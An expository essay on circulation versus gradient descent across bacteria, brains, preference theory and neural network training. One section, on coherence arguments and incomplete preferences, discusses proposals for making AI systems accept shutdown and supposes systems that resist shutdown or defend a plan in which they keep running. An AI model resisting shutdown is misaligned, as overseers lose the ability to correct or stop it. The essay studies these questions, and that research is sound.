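Some strains of *E. coli* make a toxin called colicin. *Spatial structure*, a review of microbial communities, explains that producers kill sensitive bacteria, sensitive bacteria outgrow resistant ones because resistance slows growth, and resistant bacteria outgrow producers because making the toxin slows growth even more.

In 2002, biologists at Stanford and Yale grew all three strains together in three ways. In shaken flasks, any cell could meet any other. On undisturbed plates, cells interacted only with their neighbors, and the researchers used velvet to transfer the pattern of colonies to a fresh plate each day. On another set of plates, they pressed the colonies onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the pattern.

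On the undisturbed plates, all three strains remained abundant for the whole week, or about 66 generations. Photographs showed patches of resistant cells advancing on producers, and producers advancing on sensitive cells. In the flasks and on the scrambled plates, the sensitive strain and the producers fell below detectable levels, leaving only the resistant strain.

The same circular contest therefore led to permanent turnover on the undisturbed plates and to a single winner in the other settings, including the flasks, where the population stopped changing. The total numbers on the undisturbed plates looked fairly steady while the patches kept displacing one another, so someone who only counted cells would have missed the circulation.

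### Currents in cilia and brains

The hidden current in the previous section's three-state example raises the same difficulty. In 2016, Christopher Battle and colleagues published a method for looking for such currents under a microscope. They filmed a moving filament and described its shape with a few numbers, such as how strongly it bends near its base. They divided the space of shapes into boxes and counted how often the filament crossed between neighboring boxes in each direction. Under detailed balance, the two counts for each pair of boxes would differ only by chance.

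Researchers first looked for circulation in the beating flagellum of a single-celled alga, where it was already obvious. They then filmed primary cilia, short hairs on kidney cells that jiggle irregularly instead of beating. This motion looks like the random jostling of any small object in warm water, but counts of transitions between the cilia's shapes showed a net current, so no potential combined with ordinary thermal noise could account for it.

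In 2021 Christopher Lynn and colleagues applied a similar analysis to the human brain. They used scans of blood oxygen from 590 healthy adults, taken at rest and during seven tasks, including gambling, remembering pictures and moving parts of the body. At rest, the brain's activity almost satisfied detailed balance. During the tasks it clearly circulated, and departed further from balance when the task required more physical or mental effort. Blood oxygen changes slowly and each measurement averages over many neurons, so faster or finer currents could well exist at rest without appearing in the scans.

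In 2025, Ramón Nartallo-Kaluarachchi and colleagues reported on much faster magnetic recordings of brain activity in people recognizing melodies they had memorized. This activity was less reversible in regions involved in cognition than in regions that mainly process sound and other sensations.

These measurements rule out describing brain activity as descent in a landscape with ordinary noise, but they do not count against describing people as pursuing goals. The volunteers' brain activity circulated most when they were trying to win a bet or remember a picture, which is when a fixed objective best predicts a person's behavior.

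### Behavior that goals predict

The bacterium *E. coli* also behaves in a simple way that one can predict from a goal. It swims in a straight line for about a second, tumbles for about a tenth of a second and sets off in a random new direction. It senses changes in sugar concentration over time because it is too small to compare the concentrations at its two ends reliably. Its receptors and the proteins they signal to in effect compare the past second with the few seconds before. If the concentration of an attractive chemical is rising, the next tumble comes later, so the bacterium drifts toward higher concentrations. This behavior is called *chemotaxis*.

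If we assume that the cell heads for higher concentrations, we can predict where it will end up from many starting points without knowing its individual tumbles. Assuming that it heads for food gives worse predictions, because *E. coli* swims toward some chemicals it cannot use and ignores some that it can, as Julius Adler showed in 1969. A narrower goal also gives better predictions for the cells that turned on their lactose genes for the indigestible TMG.

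Chemotaxis also depends on a circulating flow inside the cell, which helps make the cell's behavior goal-directed. For the comparison to work over a wide range of concentrations, the receptors must keep adjusting to the present level. Ganhui Lan and colleagues showed in 2012 that in models of this kind of adjustment, maintaining the adapted state takes a constant supply of energy and breaks detailed balance.

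Temperature regulation is a stronger case, because the same goal predicts different actions. A person who is too cold shivers, puts on a coat or moves nearer the fire. Lizards make little heat of their own, but they can warm themselves by choosing where to sit. In 1974 Linda Vaughn and colleagues injected desert iguanas with dead bacteria, and the animals chose places that kept their bodies about 2°C warmer than usual. Someone could have predicted this by supposing that infection raises an animal's target body temperature, but not by knowing only that mammals run a fever by shivering.

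### Where philosophers draw the line

In 1961, Ernest Nagel tried to say what such cases have in common without mentioning minds. He called a system *directively organized* toward a condition if, when one part changes in a way that would otherwise end the condition, other parts change in response and preserve it. He also required that the general laws of nature allow the parts to vary independently. For example, a thermostat's wiring makes the furnace respond to the cold, but no law of physics forbids a cold room with the furnace off.

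The independence requirement excludes a ball in a bowl. The ball returns to the bottom after a push, but its displacement alone determines the force that brings it back. The bacterium qualifies because its response to rising sugar depends on how the cell is built. Mutants that lack the signaling protein CheY swim without tumbling, however the sugar concentration changes. The zero-sum rock-paper-scissors population does not qualify because nothing brings it back to its old cycle after a push.

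Friedman's lizards are harder to classify. Their mix of colors recovers after a disturbance, and one could say that the shares of each color alone determine the selection that restores them, as with the ball. But one could also say that the payoffs depend on how lizards fight and court, just as the bacterium's tumbling depends on its proteins. To apply Nagel's test, we must first decide what counts as a general law and what counts as part of the system's organization, and I see no way to decide that from the motion alone.

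The biologist Daniel McShea instead explains goal-directedness by looking outside the system. In his account, a goal-directed thing moves within a larger structure, or field, that directs it without determining exactly what it does. This explains why the thing returns to its course after an error and finds that course from many starting points, the two features he takes as the marks of goal-directedness. For example, a sugar gradient extends far beyond the bacterium it directs, and the bacterium's random tumbles leave the details of its route open.

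The ball is a marginal case of goal-directedness for McShea. Gravity and the bowl are larger than the ball and bring it back from any side, but they also determine its path almost completely. The zero-sum population again does not qualify, because the pressure on each type comes from the other types and no outside field directs the population toward a particular mix. McShea counts evolution as goal-directed where the environment guides a population. The lizards partly fit this description, since the climate helps set the mix they move toward.

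Other writers have tried to base goals on dissipation. Rod Swenson holds that systems take whichever available path produces entropy fastest, and that the striving of organisms is an example of this. Froese, Karelin and Ikegami, in *Making mind matter with irruption theory*, object that this account does not distinguish organisms from convection cells, the rolling patterns that form in a fluid heated from below. An organism that always used up its energy as fast as possible would soon die. Froese and colleagues propose that goal-directedness must make a measurable difference to behavior, and they speculate that it shows up as extra unpredictability in the body and faster entropy production. Lynn's brain scans do not clearly support this proposal, because Lynn and colleagues produced similar currents in a model just by making the influence between its elements stronger in one direction than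 in the other.

None of these accounts requires a goal to be a state of rest, and a system can also regulate a cycle. The heart's pacemaker cells charge and discharge about once a second, and their voltage follows a limit cycle, so it cannot be descending a potential. But the rate of the cycle responds to the body's needs. When a person stands up, blood collects in the legs and arterial pressure drops. Sensors in the neck and chest detect the drop, and nerves speed up the heart and narrow the blood vessels within seconds. We can predict the change in rate by assuming that the system keeps blood pressure steady. The heartbeat also meets Nagel's requirement of independence, since a transplanted heart, whose nerves surgeons have cut, keeps beating but is slow to speed up when the recipient stands.

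## Can path-dependent or circular preferences survive?

A utility function has the same form as a potential, because it assigns one number to each option. If an apple is worth 5 pence to a trader, a banana 6 and a carrot 7, the trader will pay up to 1 penny to swap the apple for the banana and up to 2 pence to swap the apple for the carrot. The gains and losses in value over any series of swaps that leads back to the apple add up to zero, as the loop test for a potential requires.

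Preferences can fail this loop test. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023) gives the example of a trader who pays 1 penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The trader ends up with an apple again and 3 pence less. If the trader's preferences stay the same, anyone who repeats the three offers can collect another 3 pence. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. No utility function over the three fruits fits the trader's choices, because the banana would need a higher number than the apple, the carrot a higher number than the banana, and the apple a higher number than the carrot.

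### Removing the circle

Circular preferences can still contain a ranking. Suppose someone prefers A to B by 3 pence and B to C by 3 pence, but is indifferent between C and A. If they start with C, they will pay 3 pence for B and 3 more for A, then swap A for C for free, losing 6 pence each time they complete the cycle.

We can split these preferences into a consistent ranking and a circular part, much as the Helmholtz-Hodge decomposition splits a flow. The margins of A over B, B over C and C over A are 3, 3 and 0, which add up to 6. Subtracting 2 from each leaves 1, 1 and −2, which add up to zero and match utilities of 1 for A, 0 for B and −1 for C. The circular part is the 2 subtracted from each margin, and it accounts for all 6 pence the person loses per lap.

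In the plane, the split depended on the edge of the region. Three options have no edge, so the margins can be split in only one way into a consistent ranking plus an equal amount around the loop. That ranking is also the consistent ranking closest to the original margins, measured by the sum of squared changes. This measure weights all three comparisons equally. If a change to the tie between A and C counts four times as much as a change to either of the others, the closest ranking puts A ahead of B by only a third of a penny. Even with equal weights, the ranking puts A ahead of C by 2 pence, although the person had called it a tie.

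Michael Aird and Justin Shovelain, of the research organization Convergence Analysis, proposed removing the circular part of people's preferences to make them consistent. They imagined a buyer, Alice, who prefers car A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. They planned to place the cars on a plane by weight and sportiness, extend Alice's choices to a flow over the whole plane, remove its rotational component and derive a utility function from the rest. They had not yet carried out this plan, which they hoped would help AI systems learn what people want. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences* has the broader aim of finding procedures that make the preferences of real systems more consistent.

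Linda Linsefors, who had independently thought of a similar model, objected that a person can reasonably want to go in a circle. Someone who likes variety might want pasta after curry, pizza after pasta and curry after pizza. If these preferences are equally strong, they are entirely circular, and removing the circular part leaves a three-way tie. An assistant who relied on that ranking might serve curry every night. In Linsefors's view, circular preferences are inconsistent if they compare whole histories of the world, but not if they compare its states at particular moments.

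### Pressure toward consistency

Money pumps are the basis of *coherence arguments*, which conclude that a capable agent will act as if it maximized expected utility. Expected utility is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. According to a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, an agent acts this way if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
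- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still prefers A when both options come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C, provided that the chance of C is small enough.

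A full coherence argument needs to show that violating any of these conditions leads to a sure loss. Bales points out that nobody has shown this for continuity. An agent that violates it might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent chance of disaster, and also pay a penny to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance. That may be unwise, but it isn't a sure loss, because the agent gets a lower chance of disaster in return.

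A money pump may do little harm, because someone has to know the agent's preferences, want to exploit them and have the right goods to offer. Con artists and bullies can also take advantage of people whose preferences are perfectly consistent, so removing circular preferences gives limited protection. Removing them also takes effort that could have gone into other skills, and computing expected utilities exactly is often impractical.

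Bales also gives a reason a system might keep its circular preferences. Suppose an AI system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and is designing a successor. To be consistent, the successor has to lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor instead prefers A to C, it will pay to swap C for A, which the original system regards as paying to make things worse.

Groups of people do keep circular preferences. On a company board, Alice might rank three plans Z, X, Y, while Bob ranks them X, Y, Z and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each director is consistent, but the board votes two to one for X over Y, for Y over Z and for Z over X. Companies face strong competition, yet many boards still decide by majority vote. Bales infers that circular preferences do these companies little harm, or that the benefits of voting outweigh the harm. He expects exploitation to push AI systems toward consistency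 mainly in situations they meet often, or where someone is likely to exploit them.

### Refusing to trade

Preferences can depend on the past without being circular. *Why Subagents?* (Wentworth, 2019) describes someone who prefers a pizza with pepperoni, mushrooms or both to a plain cheese pizza, and prefers both toppings to either alone, but won't trade pepperoni for mushrooms or mushrooms for pepperoni. If they start with cheese and are offered a pepperoni pizza and a mushroom pizza in turn, they take whichever comes first and refuse to swap it for the other, so the pizza they end up with depends on the order of the offers.

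This refusal differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would swap back and forth for free. The refusal also protects the person from money pumps. A money pump works only if the person accepts a series of trades that leads back to the start, but this person accepts only trades that add a topping and remove none, so they never return to the start.

If we number the pizzas 0 for cheese, 1 for pepperoni, 2 for mushrooms and 3 for both, the number rises with every trade the person accepts. Wentworth calls this numbering a weak utility function. It is like a Lyapunov function with its sign reversed, and has the same limitation. Mushrooms have a higher number than pepperoni, but the person wouldn't swap pepperoni for mushrooms.

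Wentworth's alternative is a committee whose members each have a veto. Suppose there are two members, one who cares only about pepperoni and one who cares only about mushrooms. If we write their utilities as a pair, cheese is (0, 0), pepperoni is (1, 0), mushrooms are (0, 1) and both toppings are (1, 1). The committee accepts a trade if it raises at least one of the two numbers and lowers neither. If there are finitely many options, such a committee can represent any preferences without circles, though it may need more than two members. Mathematicians call the smallest number of members needed the *order dimension*, which is 2 for these pizzas.

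Wentworth handles other kinds of path dependence by adding hidden variables to the options, much as Preisach added switches to the state of iron. For example, a traveler might prefer New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The conflict disappears if we treat "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia" as separate states. The traveler can't trade one for the other, so the committee doesn't have to rank them.

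In a financial market, the hidden variable is how wealth is divided among the traders. If a price swing makes the bold traders richer and the cautious ones poorer, the market as a whole may hold different investments afterward, even if prices return to where they were. Economists say such a market has no "representative agent", meaning that no single utility function describes its choices. Wentworth thinks people may also be better described as committees than as single maximizers. The mathematics shows only that a committee could make the same choices, not that a brain contains separate parts that negotiate.

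### Contracts that fill the gaps

By 2023 Wentworth had changed his mind about whether such an agent loses anything. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argue that the members of a committee can gain by making a contract that gives the committee complete preferences. In their example, two friends have to share a pizza, and each can veto any swap. Their utilities are as follows:

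| Pizza | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

Suppose that on half of all evenings John and David start with mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and on the other half they start with anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the first swap and David vetoes the second, so John's average utility is 1.5 and David's is 2. If they both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy on half the evenings and pepperoni on the other half, which raises John's average to 2 and David's to 2.5. They eat anchovy as often as before, but have replaced mushroom with pepperoni, which they both prefer.

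A simple contract doesn't always help both of them. If they start with mushroom on only a quarter of the evenings, giving up both vetoes lowers David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by making the contract random. If David gives up his veto with probability one third, they again eat anchovy as often as before, and each gains 0.25.

The argument requires three options like mushroom, pepperoni and anchovy, where the pair as a whole prefers pepperoni to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of the others. Wentworth and Lorell argue that if no three options have this pattern, a single utility function describes the preferences, provided that the agent needs a small incentive to trade between options with equal utility. The pizza example in *Why Subagents?* doesn't have the pattern, because the person lacks a preference only between pepperoni and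 mushrooms. Utilities of 0 for cheese, 1 for either topping and 2 for both would explain the person's choices without a committee.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley gives a test for telling a gap in someone's preferences from a tie. Suppose you can't choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they are tied, adding a dollar to the egg will make you choose the egg. If you still can't choose, you have a gap. The egg, the egg with a dollar, and the album are then the three options that Wentworth and Lorell need, since you prefer the egg with a dollar to the egg alone but can't compare either with the album.

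Wentworth and Lorell list several weaknesses in their argument. John and David look ahead when they sign the contract, but ignore the future when they accept or veto swaps. The argument also assumes that they expect the same offers, that their contract is binding and that negotiations don't break down. If they learn more about the offers later, the contract may have to change. Wentworth and Lorell answer the first point by suggesting that the foresight might come from a designer, evolution or a training process that sets the preferences of an agent that doesn't look ahead.

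### Planning around the gaps

The dispute matters for AI because Thornley has proposed using gaps in preferences to build systems that let people turn them off. A system with no preference between shutting down sooner and later would have no reason to give up anything to get either. But if it has an incentive to fill that gap, it might come to prefer one and act to bring it about. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the proposal fails unless someone can get around their argument.

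Thornley replies that the theorems behind coherence arguments don't show that gaps leave an agent worse off. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for instance, assumes completeness, so it doesn't show what happens to an agent without it. There is a money pump for gaps, but unlike the one for circles, it relies on trades that the agent's preferences allow but don't require. Someone who has the egg and a dollar might swap both for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and so lose a dollar.

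An agent can avoid the loss by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Under this policy, a person who gave up the egg and the dollar for the album will then refuse the egg alone. Thornley shows that the policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming and it can predict its own later choices. The agent must also remember what it has turned down, so two people with the same album may respond differently to the same offer of an egg, depending on what each gave up to get the album.

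Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that a rule of this kind, Dynamic Strong Maximality, also works when chance affects the outcomes. An agent using this rule compares whole plans and never follows one that is strictly worse than another it could have chosen earlier.

Suppose a single agent has both John's and David's tastes, and prefers one plan to another only if the plan scores higher on both. If the agent has mushroom on half the evenings and anchovy on the other half, it has four plans:

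| Plan | John's taste | David's taste |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 1.5 | 2 |
| Accept both | 2 | 2.5 |
| Accept only anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Accept only pepperoni | 2.5 | 1.5 |

Petersen's rule excludes refusing both swaps, because accepting both would score higher on each taste. It allows the other three plans, since none beats another on both tastes. By planning ahead, the agent avoids the loss that Wentworth and Lorell describe and still has preference gaps between the remaining plans. Their argument is strongest against an agent that judges each swap separately.

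An observer might still be unable to tell this agent from one with complete preferences, because some single utility function fits whichever plan the agent follows. For example, adding the two scores favors accepting both swaps, while counting David's taste three times as much as John's favors accepting only anchovy. Petersen compares this to a hungry and thirsty mule that has no preference between hay and water. Once the mule starts walking toward the hay, we can predict where it will stop, but that doesn't show it preferred hay at the start.

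Petersen also considers whether following the rule would gradually fill the gaps, a process he calls "trammelling". If the agent doesn't know what choices it will face, some gaps can fill. But he proves that none fill unless new options appear, and that some sets of options stay unranked however many choices the agent makes.

For shutdown, though, what the agent does after choosing a plan may matter more than whether it could have chosen another. A system that arbitrarily picks a plan in which it keeps running might defend that plan as firmly as if it had always preferred it. Thornley answers that resisting shutdown uses up time and energy. He would train the system to reject any action that leaves it worse off at some possible shutdown time and no better off at any other. The system would then strictly prefer not to resist, and filling gaps in its preferences could not reverse this. The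 approach fails if resisting uses nothing the system would otherwise use, as might happen in a system with idle computing power.

Bales suspects, contrary to Thornley, that there is a sound exploitation argument for completeness if the aim is only to predict how AI systems will behave. The egg example helps explain how both could be right. In that example, someone who follows Thornley's policy makes the same choices as a person who considers the album and the egg with a dollar equally good, and both better than the egg alone. That may be enough to predict those trades. But if each later had to choose between the album and the egg with two dollars, only the person with complete preferences would be certain to take the egg and the money.

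### Utility over whole histories

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued in 2018 that coherence arguments cannot show that an agent has goals, because any behavior maximizes some utility function over whole histories. One such function assigns, for each history, 1 to the action the agent would take next and 0 to every other action. Even a robot that only twitches then gets a perfect score. This function is as empty as one that assigns 1 to whatever happened, though it also covers what the agent would do in circumstances that never arise. To write it down, one must already know what the agent would do in every circumstance.

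*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts the logic but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, likewise argues that the coherence arguments still give some reason to expect goal-directed AI. Bales partly agrees with Shah, saying that we can infer nothing from expected utility until we restrict which utility functions an AI system might have. Those restrictions have to come from knowledge about AI systems, such as how developers train them, and money pumps can't provide that knowledge.

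Bales uses the fruit trader to show how easily we can remove an inconsistency by redescribing an agent's preferences. We can say that the trader values a banana more than an apple at time 1, a carrot more than a banana at time 2, and an apple more than a carrot at time 3. These preferences are consistent, but we can't use them to predict what the trader will do at time 4.

A shorter redescription does predict it. Suppose the trader's utility is 2 pence for every swap made so far in the order apple, banana, carrot, apple. This adds one variable, the number of swaps, and the preferences no longer form a circle because utility rises with each swap. This simple function predicts that the trader will pay a penny for the next swap too. It also predicts that the trader will look for people to swap with, whereas the original circular preferences predict only which offers the trader will accept. If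 the trader does go looking, the 3 pence per lap is the price of something the trader enjoys, like the fare for a scenic round trip.

We can judge the devices used to accommodate friction, memory and rotation in the same way. Once we have made the necessary measurements, we can use the damped spring's factor and Preisach's switches to predict new cases. But the metric that turns a spiral into steepest descent adds no predictions to those we could already make from the flow.

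*Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) gives an example in which a small amount of memory is enough. An agent can either work or play each day. A day of play is worth 0.5 today, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3 today and loses only a tenth of its value with each day of delay. Working forever is worth 3.00 in total, while playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20, the most of any plan. So the agent plays today. If it repeats the calculation from scratch each day, it will play forever, which is worth only 1.00.

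Pitis proves that this kind of problem arises in general. If objectives lose value at different rates, no reward that ignores the past can combine them and also meet a few plausible conditions, one of which is that today's plans for tomorrow agree with tomorrow's preferences. The solution is to remember one extra number per objective, which in this example can be how much that objective's weight has fallen since the first day. On the second day, play is then worth 0.25 and work is worth 0.27, so the agent starts working and never goes back to playing.

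## Does training a network follow a gradient?

Bales argued that we can learn little about an AI system from expected utility unless we also know something else about it, such as how developers train it. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a long list of numbers called *weights*. Developers adjust the weights step by step to lower the network's loss on a set of examples. The state space is the set of all possible weights, and the loss is each state's height, so training at first looks like descent.

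In *gradient descent*, each step changes the weights by the downhill slope of the loss times a small step size η. If every step uses all the training examples and η is tiny, the weights follow a gradient flow whose potential is the loss and whose metric is ordinary distance. Developers of large networks instead take steps of noticeable size, estimate the slope from a few examples at a time, and modify the estimate before using it. In reinforcement learning, some common updates are not the slope of any function.

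### Steps of noticeable size

Suppose the loss is x²/2 and the learning rate η is 0.1. One step takes x from 1 to 0.9, whereas gradient flow would take it to 0.905 in the same time. If we then try to reverse the step by climbing the slope at 0.9, we reach 0.99 instead of 1. *Thermodynamic Irreversibility of Training Algorithms* (Ziyin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses this gap as one measure of how irreversible training is. Finite steps closely follow the gradient flow of a slightly different potential, the loss plus η/4 times its squared slope. Here that potential is 0.525x², and its flow takes x from 1 to 0.900.

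The extra term favors weights where the slope is gentle. Ziyin and colleagues partly trained a small language-model-style network to reverse sequences, then made the step size five times larger or smaller. Larger steps made the network's updates fluctuate less, but they made those of a simple linear model fluctuate more, because a linear model has only one lowest point and cannot move to a gentler one.

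This correction fails when the loss curves too strongly. In a direction with curvature S, each step multiplies the distance from the bottom of the valley by 1 − ηS. If S is greater than 2/η, the weights jump across the valley and land farther up the other side each time. With η = 0.01 the limit is 200, and at a curvature of 210 each step multiplies the distance by −1.1.

In *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier with this step size, using all the examples at every step. Its *sharpness*, the largest curvature in any direction, rose to 200 by about step 2,900. Gradient flow predicted the path well until then. After that, the weights bounced across the valley in growing swings and the loss went up. Then the sharpness dropped below 200 and the swings shrank. The sharpness hovered around 200 for the rest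 of training, a regime called the *edge of stability*.

The swings cause the drop in curvature. Suppose the loss is S(y)x²/2, so that y controls how sharply the valley curves in the x direction. The slope in x changes sign whenever the weights cross the valley, so the steps in x mostly cancel. But the slope in y depends on x², which is the same on either side of the valley, so steps in y lower the curvature from both sides.

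Cohen and colleagues average out the bouncing to get a smooth path, the *central flow*. It matches gradient flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η, then moves along that boundary by dropping the part of the slope that would raise the sharpness further. The loss never rises along this path, so it is a Lyapunov function for the central flow, though not for the weights themselves. The derivation is informal, but the flow accurately predicted the averaged weights of several kinds of network. It is less accurate with very long steps or large spikes in the loss, and it doesn't cover training on small batches.

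In *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, Regis and Chewi (2026) include the bouncing in their description of training. They use a function of two successive settings of the weights, equal to the average of the two losses minus d²/η, where d is half the distance between the settings. Its stationary points are where training either stops or alternates between two settings. In their model, the midpoint of the two settings descends this function while the half-distance ascends it, so a stable alternation is typically a saddle point. They also note that the function has the same form as an action from a step-by-step version of mechanics.

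Descending in one variable while ascending in another generally produces rotation. A small shift in the half-distance changes the midpoint's velocity, and an equal shift in the midpoint changes the half-distance's velocity by the opposite amount. To pass the loop test, the two changes would have to be equal. The rotation fits the repeated rise and fall of the swings and the sharpness.

### Noise from small batches

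*Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) estimates the slope of the loss from a small random batch of examples, which adds noise to every step. If the noise were constant and equally strong in every direction, the weights would behave much like a jostled particle in a bowl, with detailed balance and the loss as the potential. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, found that almost all the noise in several small image classifiers was confined to about 1 percent of the possible directions. They proved that such uneven noise makes the weights most likely to be found near the low points of a potential other than the loss, and argued that it also keeps a current circulating.

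Uneven noise produces a current only when it is out of line with the curvature of the loss. Suppose the loss is x²/2 + 3y²/2 and the noise kicks the weights only along the diagonal x = y. After a kick from (0, 0) to (1, 1), y shrinks three times as fast as x, so the weights return through (0.5, 0.125), below the diagonal. After a kick to (−1, −1), they return above it. Both trips go clockwise, so there is a net current. If the kicks ran along the x axis or the y axis instead, the weights would return along the same line. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026), a review, reports that noise and curvature line up closely in many large networks, though the approximation behind this can be poor.

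Chaudhari and Soatto looked for circulation by training a tiny network on shrunken images of handwritten digits for 100,000 passes through the data. They found slow periodic components in the weights' movements, which random motion alone would not produce, and concluded that the most likely paths were closed loops.

In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed training on five larger networks, all image classifiers whose performance had stopped improving. The weights kept moving at a nearly constant speed and drifted ever farther from where they had been. In one network, they compared two directions in which the curvature of the loss differed about sixfold. The weights spread equally far in both, as if the curvature were the same, because noise is stronger in the more curved direction and offsets the steeper slope. This supports the claim that the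 loss is not the effective potential.

The evidence for steady currents is thinner. According to the 2026 review, most rigorous work on them still treats SGD as continuous motion with noise, and Cohen and colleagues note that such models cannot be accurate for every step size and batch size. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) splits the force on the weights into the slope of a landscape, a rotational part and a term from the noise. But it defines the landscape by how often the weights visit each state, so one can draw the landscape only after observing the training. Steady currents matter only if training lasts long enough to reach a steady state, and developers usually stop after far fewer than 100,000 passes.

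### Momentum and Adam

With momentum, each step keeps a fraction β of the weights' old velocity, often 0.9, and adds the new downhill slope. Kunin and colleagues show that the weights then move approximately like a particle with mass η(1 + β)/2 and friction 1 − β. If the learning rate η is 0.1 and β is 0.9, the mass is 0.095 and the friction is 0.1, so the weights overshoot in every direction where the curvature is above about 0.03. Without noise, this is the weakly damped spring again, which no reasonable metric turns into a gradient flow.

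Kunin and colleagues plotted position against velocity for their resumed network and saw noisy clockwise rotation, faster in some directions than in others. Because the rotation speeds rarely have simple ratios, they expect the combined path to fill a region without closing, unlike Chaudhari and Soatto's loops. This rotation is weak evidence for currents among the weights. A mass on a spring, in equilibrium with warm air that jostles it, also turns clockwise on such a plot, because a positive velocity increases its position. To derive their prediction, Kunin and colleagues also assumed that the noise is aligned with the curvature, which rules out a current in the weights alone.

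Most developers of language models use Adam or a variant of it. Adam combines momentum with a separate scale for each weight, dividing each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent slopes. If one weight has a steady slope of 100 and another a steady slope of 1, both move at about the same speed. If the scales were fixed, dividing by them would amount to a change of metric. But the scales depend on past slopes, so the metric changes during training.

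In 2018 Sashank Reddi and colleagues showed that Adam's rescaling of slopes can reverse the direction of learning. Suppose x must stay between −1 and 1, and training cycles through three examples with losses 3x, −x and −x. The total loss is x, so the best value is −1. If Adam's memory of past slopes is so short that it divides each slope by roughly its own size, the three examples move x by about −η, +η and +η, where η is the step size. Over many cycles x drifts to 1, the worst value. With a longer memory, Adam divides all three slopes by nearly the same number, and x moves toward −1. Developers normally use a much longer memory than the one that causes the drift to 1.

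### Learning from one's own estimates

In reinforcement learning, a system learns from rewards, often by estimating how much reward will follow from each state. *Temporal-difference learning* moves each estimate toward the reward just received plus a discounted estimate for the next state. It treats the next state's estimate as a fixed target even though that estimate is changing too, so the method only resembles gradient descent on a squared error.

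Suppose a system passes through states A, B and C in a repeating cycle, and each step of delay multiplies the value of a reward by 0.9. If a, b and c are the estimates and the r's are the rewards, they change at these average rates:

- a′ = r_A + 0.9b − a
- b′ = r_B + 0.9c − b
- c′ = r_C + 0.9a − c

Raising b makes a grow faster, but raising a has no direct effect on b. The matrix of these influences is therefore asymmetric, so the update is not the gradient of any function. The matrix has eigenvalues −0.1 and −1.45 ± 0.78i, and because two of them are complex, no smooth metric can make the update a gradient at the rest point. Temporal-difference learning still spirals toward the correct estimates here, and its squared distance from them always falls.

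It can also diverge, as Leemon Baird showed in 1995. A common version of his example has seven states and no rewards, so every correct estimate is 0. The estimates depend on eight weights. The estimate for state i is 2wᵢ + w₈ for the first six states and w₇ + 2w₈ for the seventh. The data cover all seven states equally, but the learner is evaluating a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that always leads to the seventh.

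If the seventh estimate is the highest, the learner raises the other six toward it. That also raises the shared weight w₈, which counts double in the seventh estimate. Updates that add 10 to each of the six add 12 to the seventh, so the gap between the six and their target widens. The seventh state's own correction is too weak to stop this, because with a discount factor of 0.99 its estimate is only 1 percent away from its target. The estimates grow without limit however small the steps are. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy proved in 1997 that estimates that are linear in the weights cannot diverge like this if the data come from the policy that the learner is evaluating.

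### Dropping a discount factor

*Policy-gradient* methods directly adjust the probabilities of actions. To follow the exact gradient of the total discounted reward, a method has to discount each reward and also shrink the updates for later decisions. Most implementations skip the shrinking because it makes late decisions count for almost nothing. Chris Nota and Philip Thomas proved in 2020 that the resulting update is not the gradient of any function. They also constructed a case in which it settles on the worst possible policy.

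Suppose, for example, that the discount factor is 0.5 per step and a single weight sets the probability of pressing a button at each of two successive moments. Pressing at the first moment gives a reward of 3 one step later, and pressing at the second gives an immediate reward of −2. Always pressing gives a total reward of 1, or 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 with discounting from the start, so it is better than never pressing on both measures. But the common update counts the first press as 1.5 and the second as the full −2, so it lowers the probability until the system never presses. With only one weight, this update is still the gradient of some function, but not of either total.

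Reinforcement learning of language models mostly avoids this problem. In most published methods, the model writes a complete answer and receives one undiscounted reward at the end, so there is no discount factor to drop. DeepSeek trained R1, its 2025 reasoning model, with one such method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Damek Davis and Benjamin Recht showed in 2025 that, with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO follows the gradient of the arcsine of the square root of p, where p is the probability of a correct answer. GRPO therefore still has a potential, which rises whenever p does.

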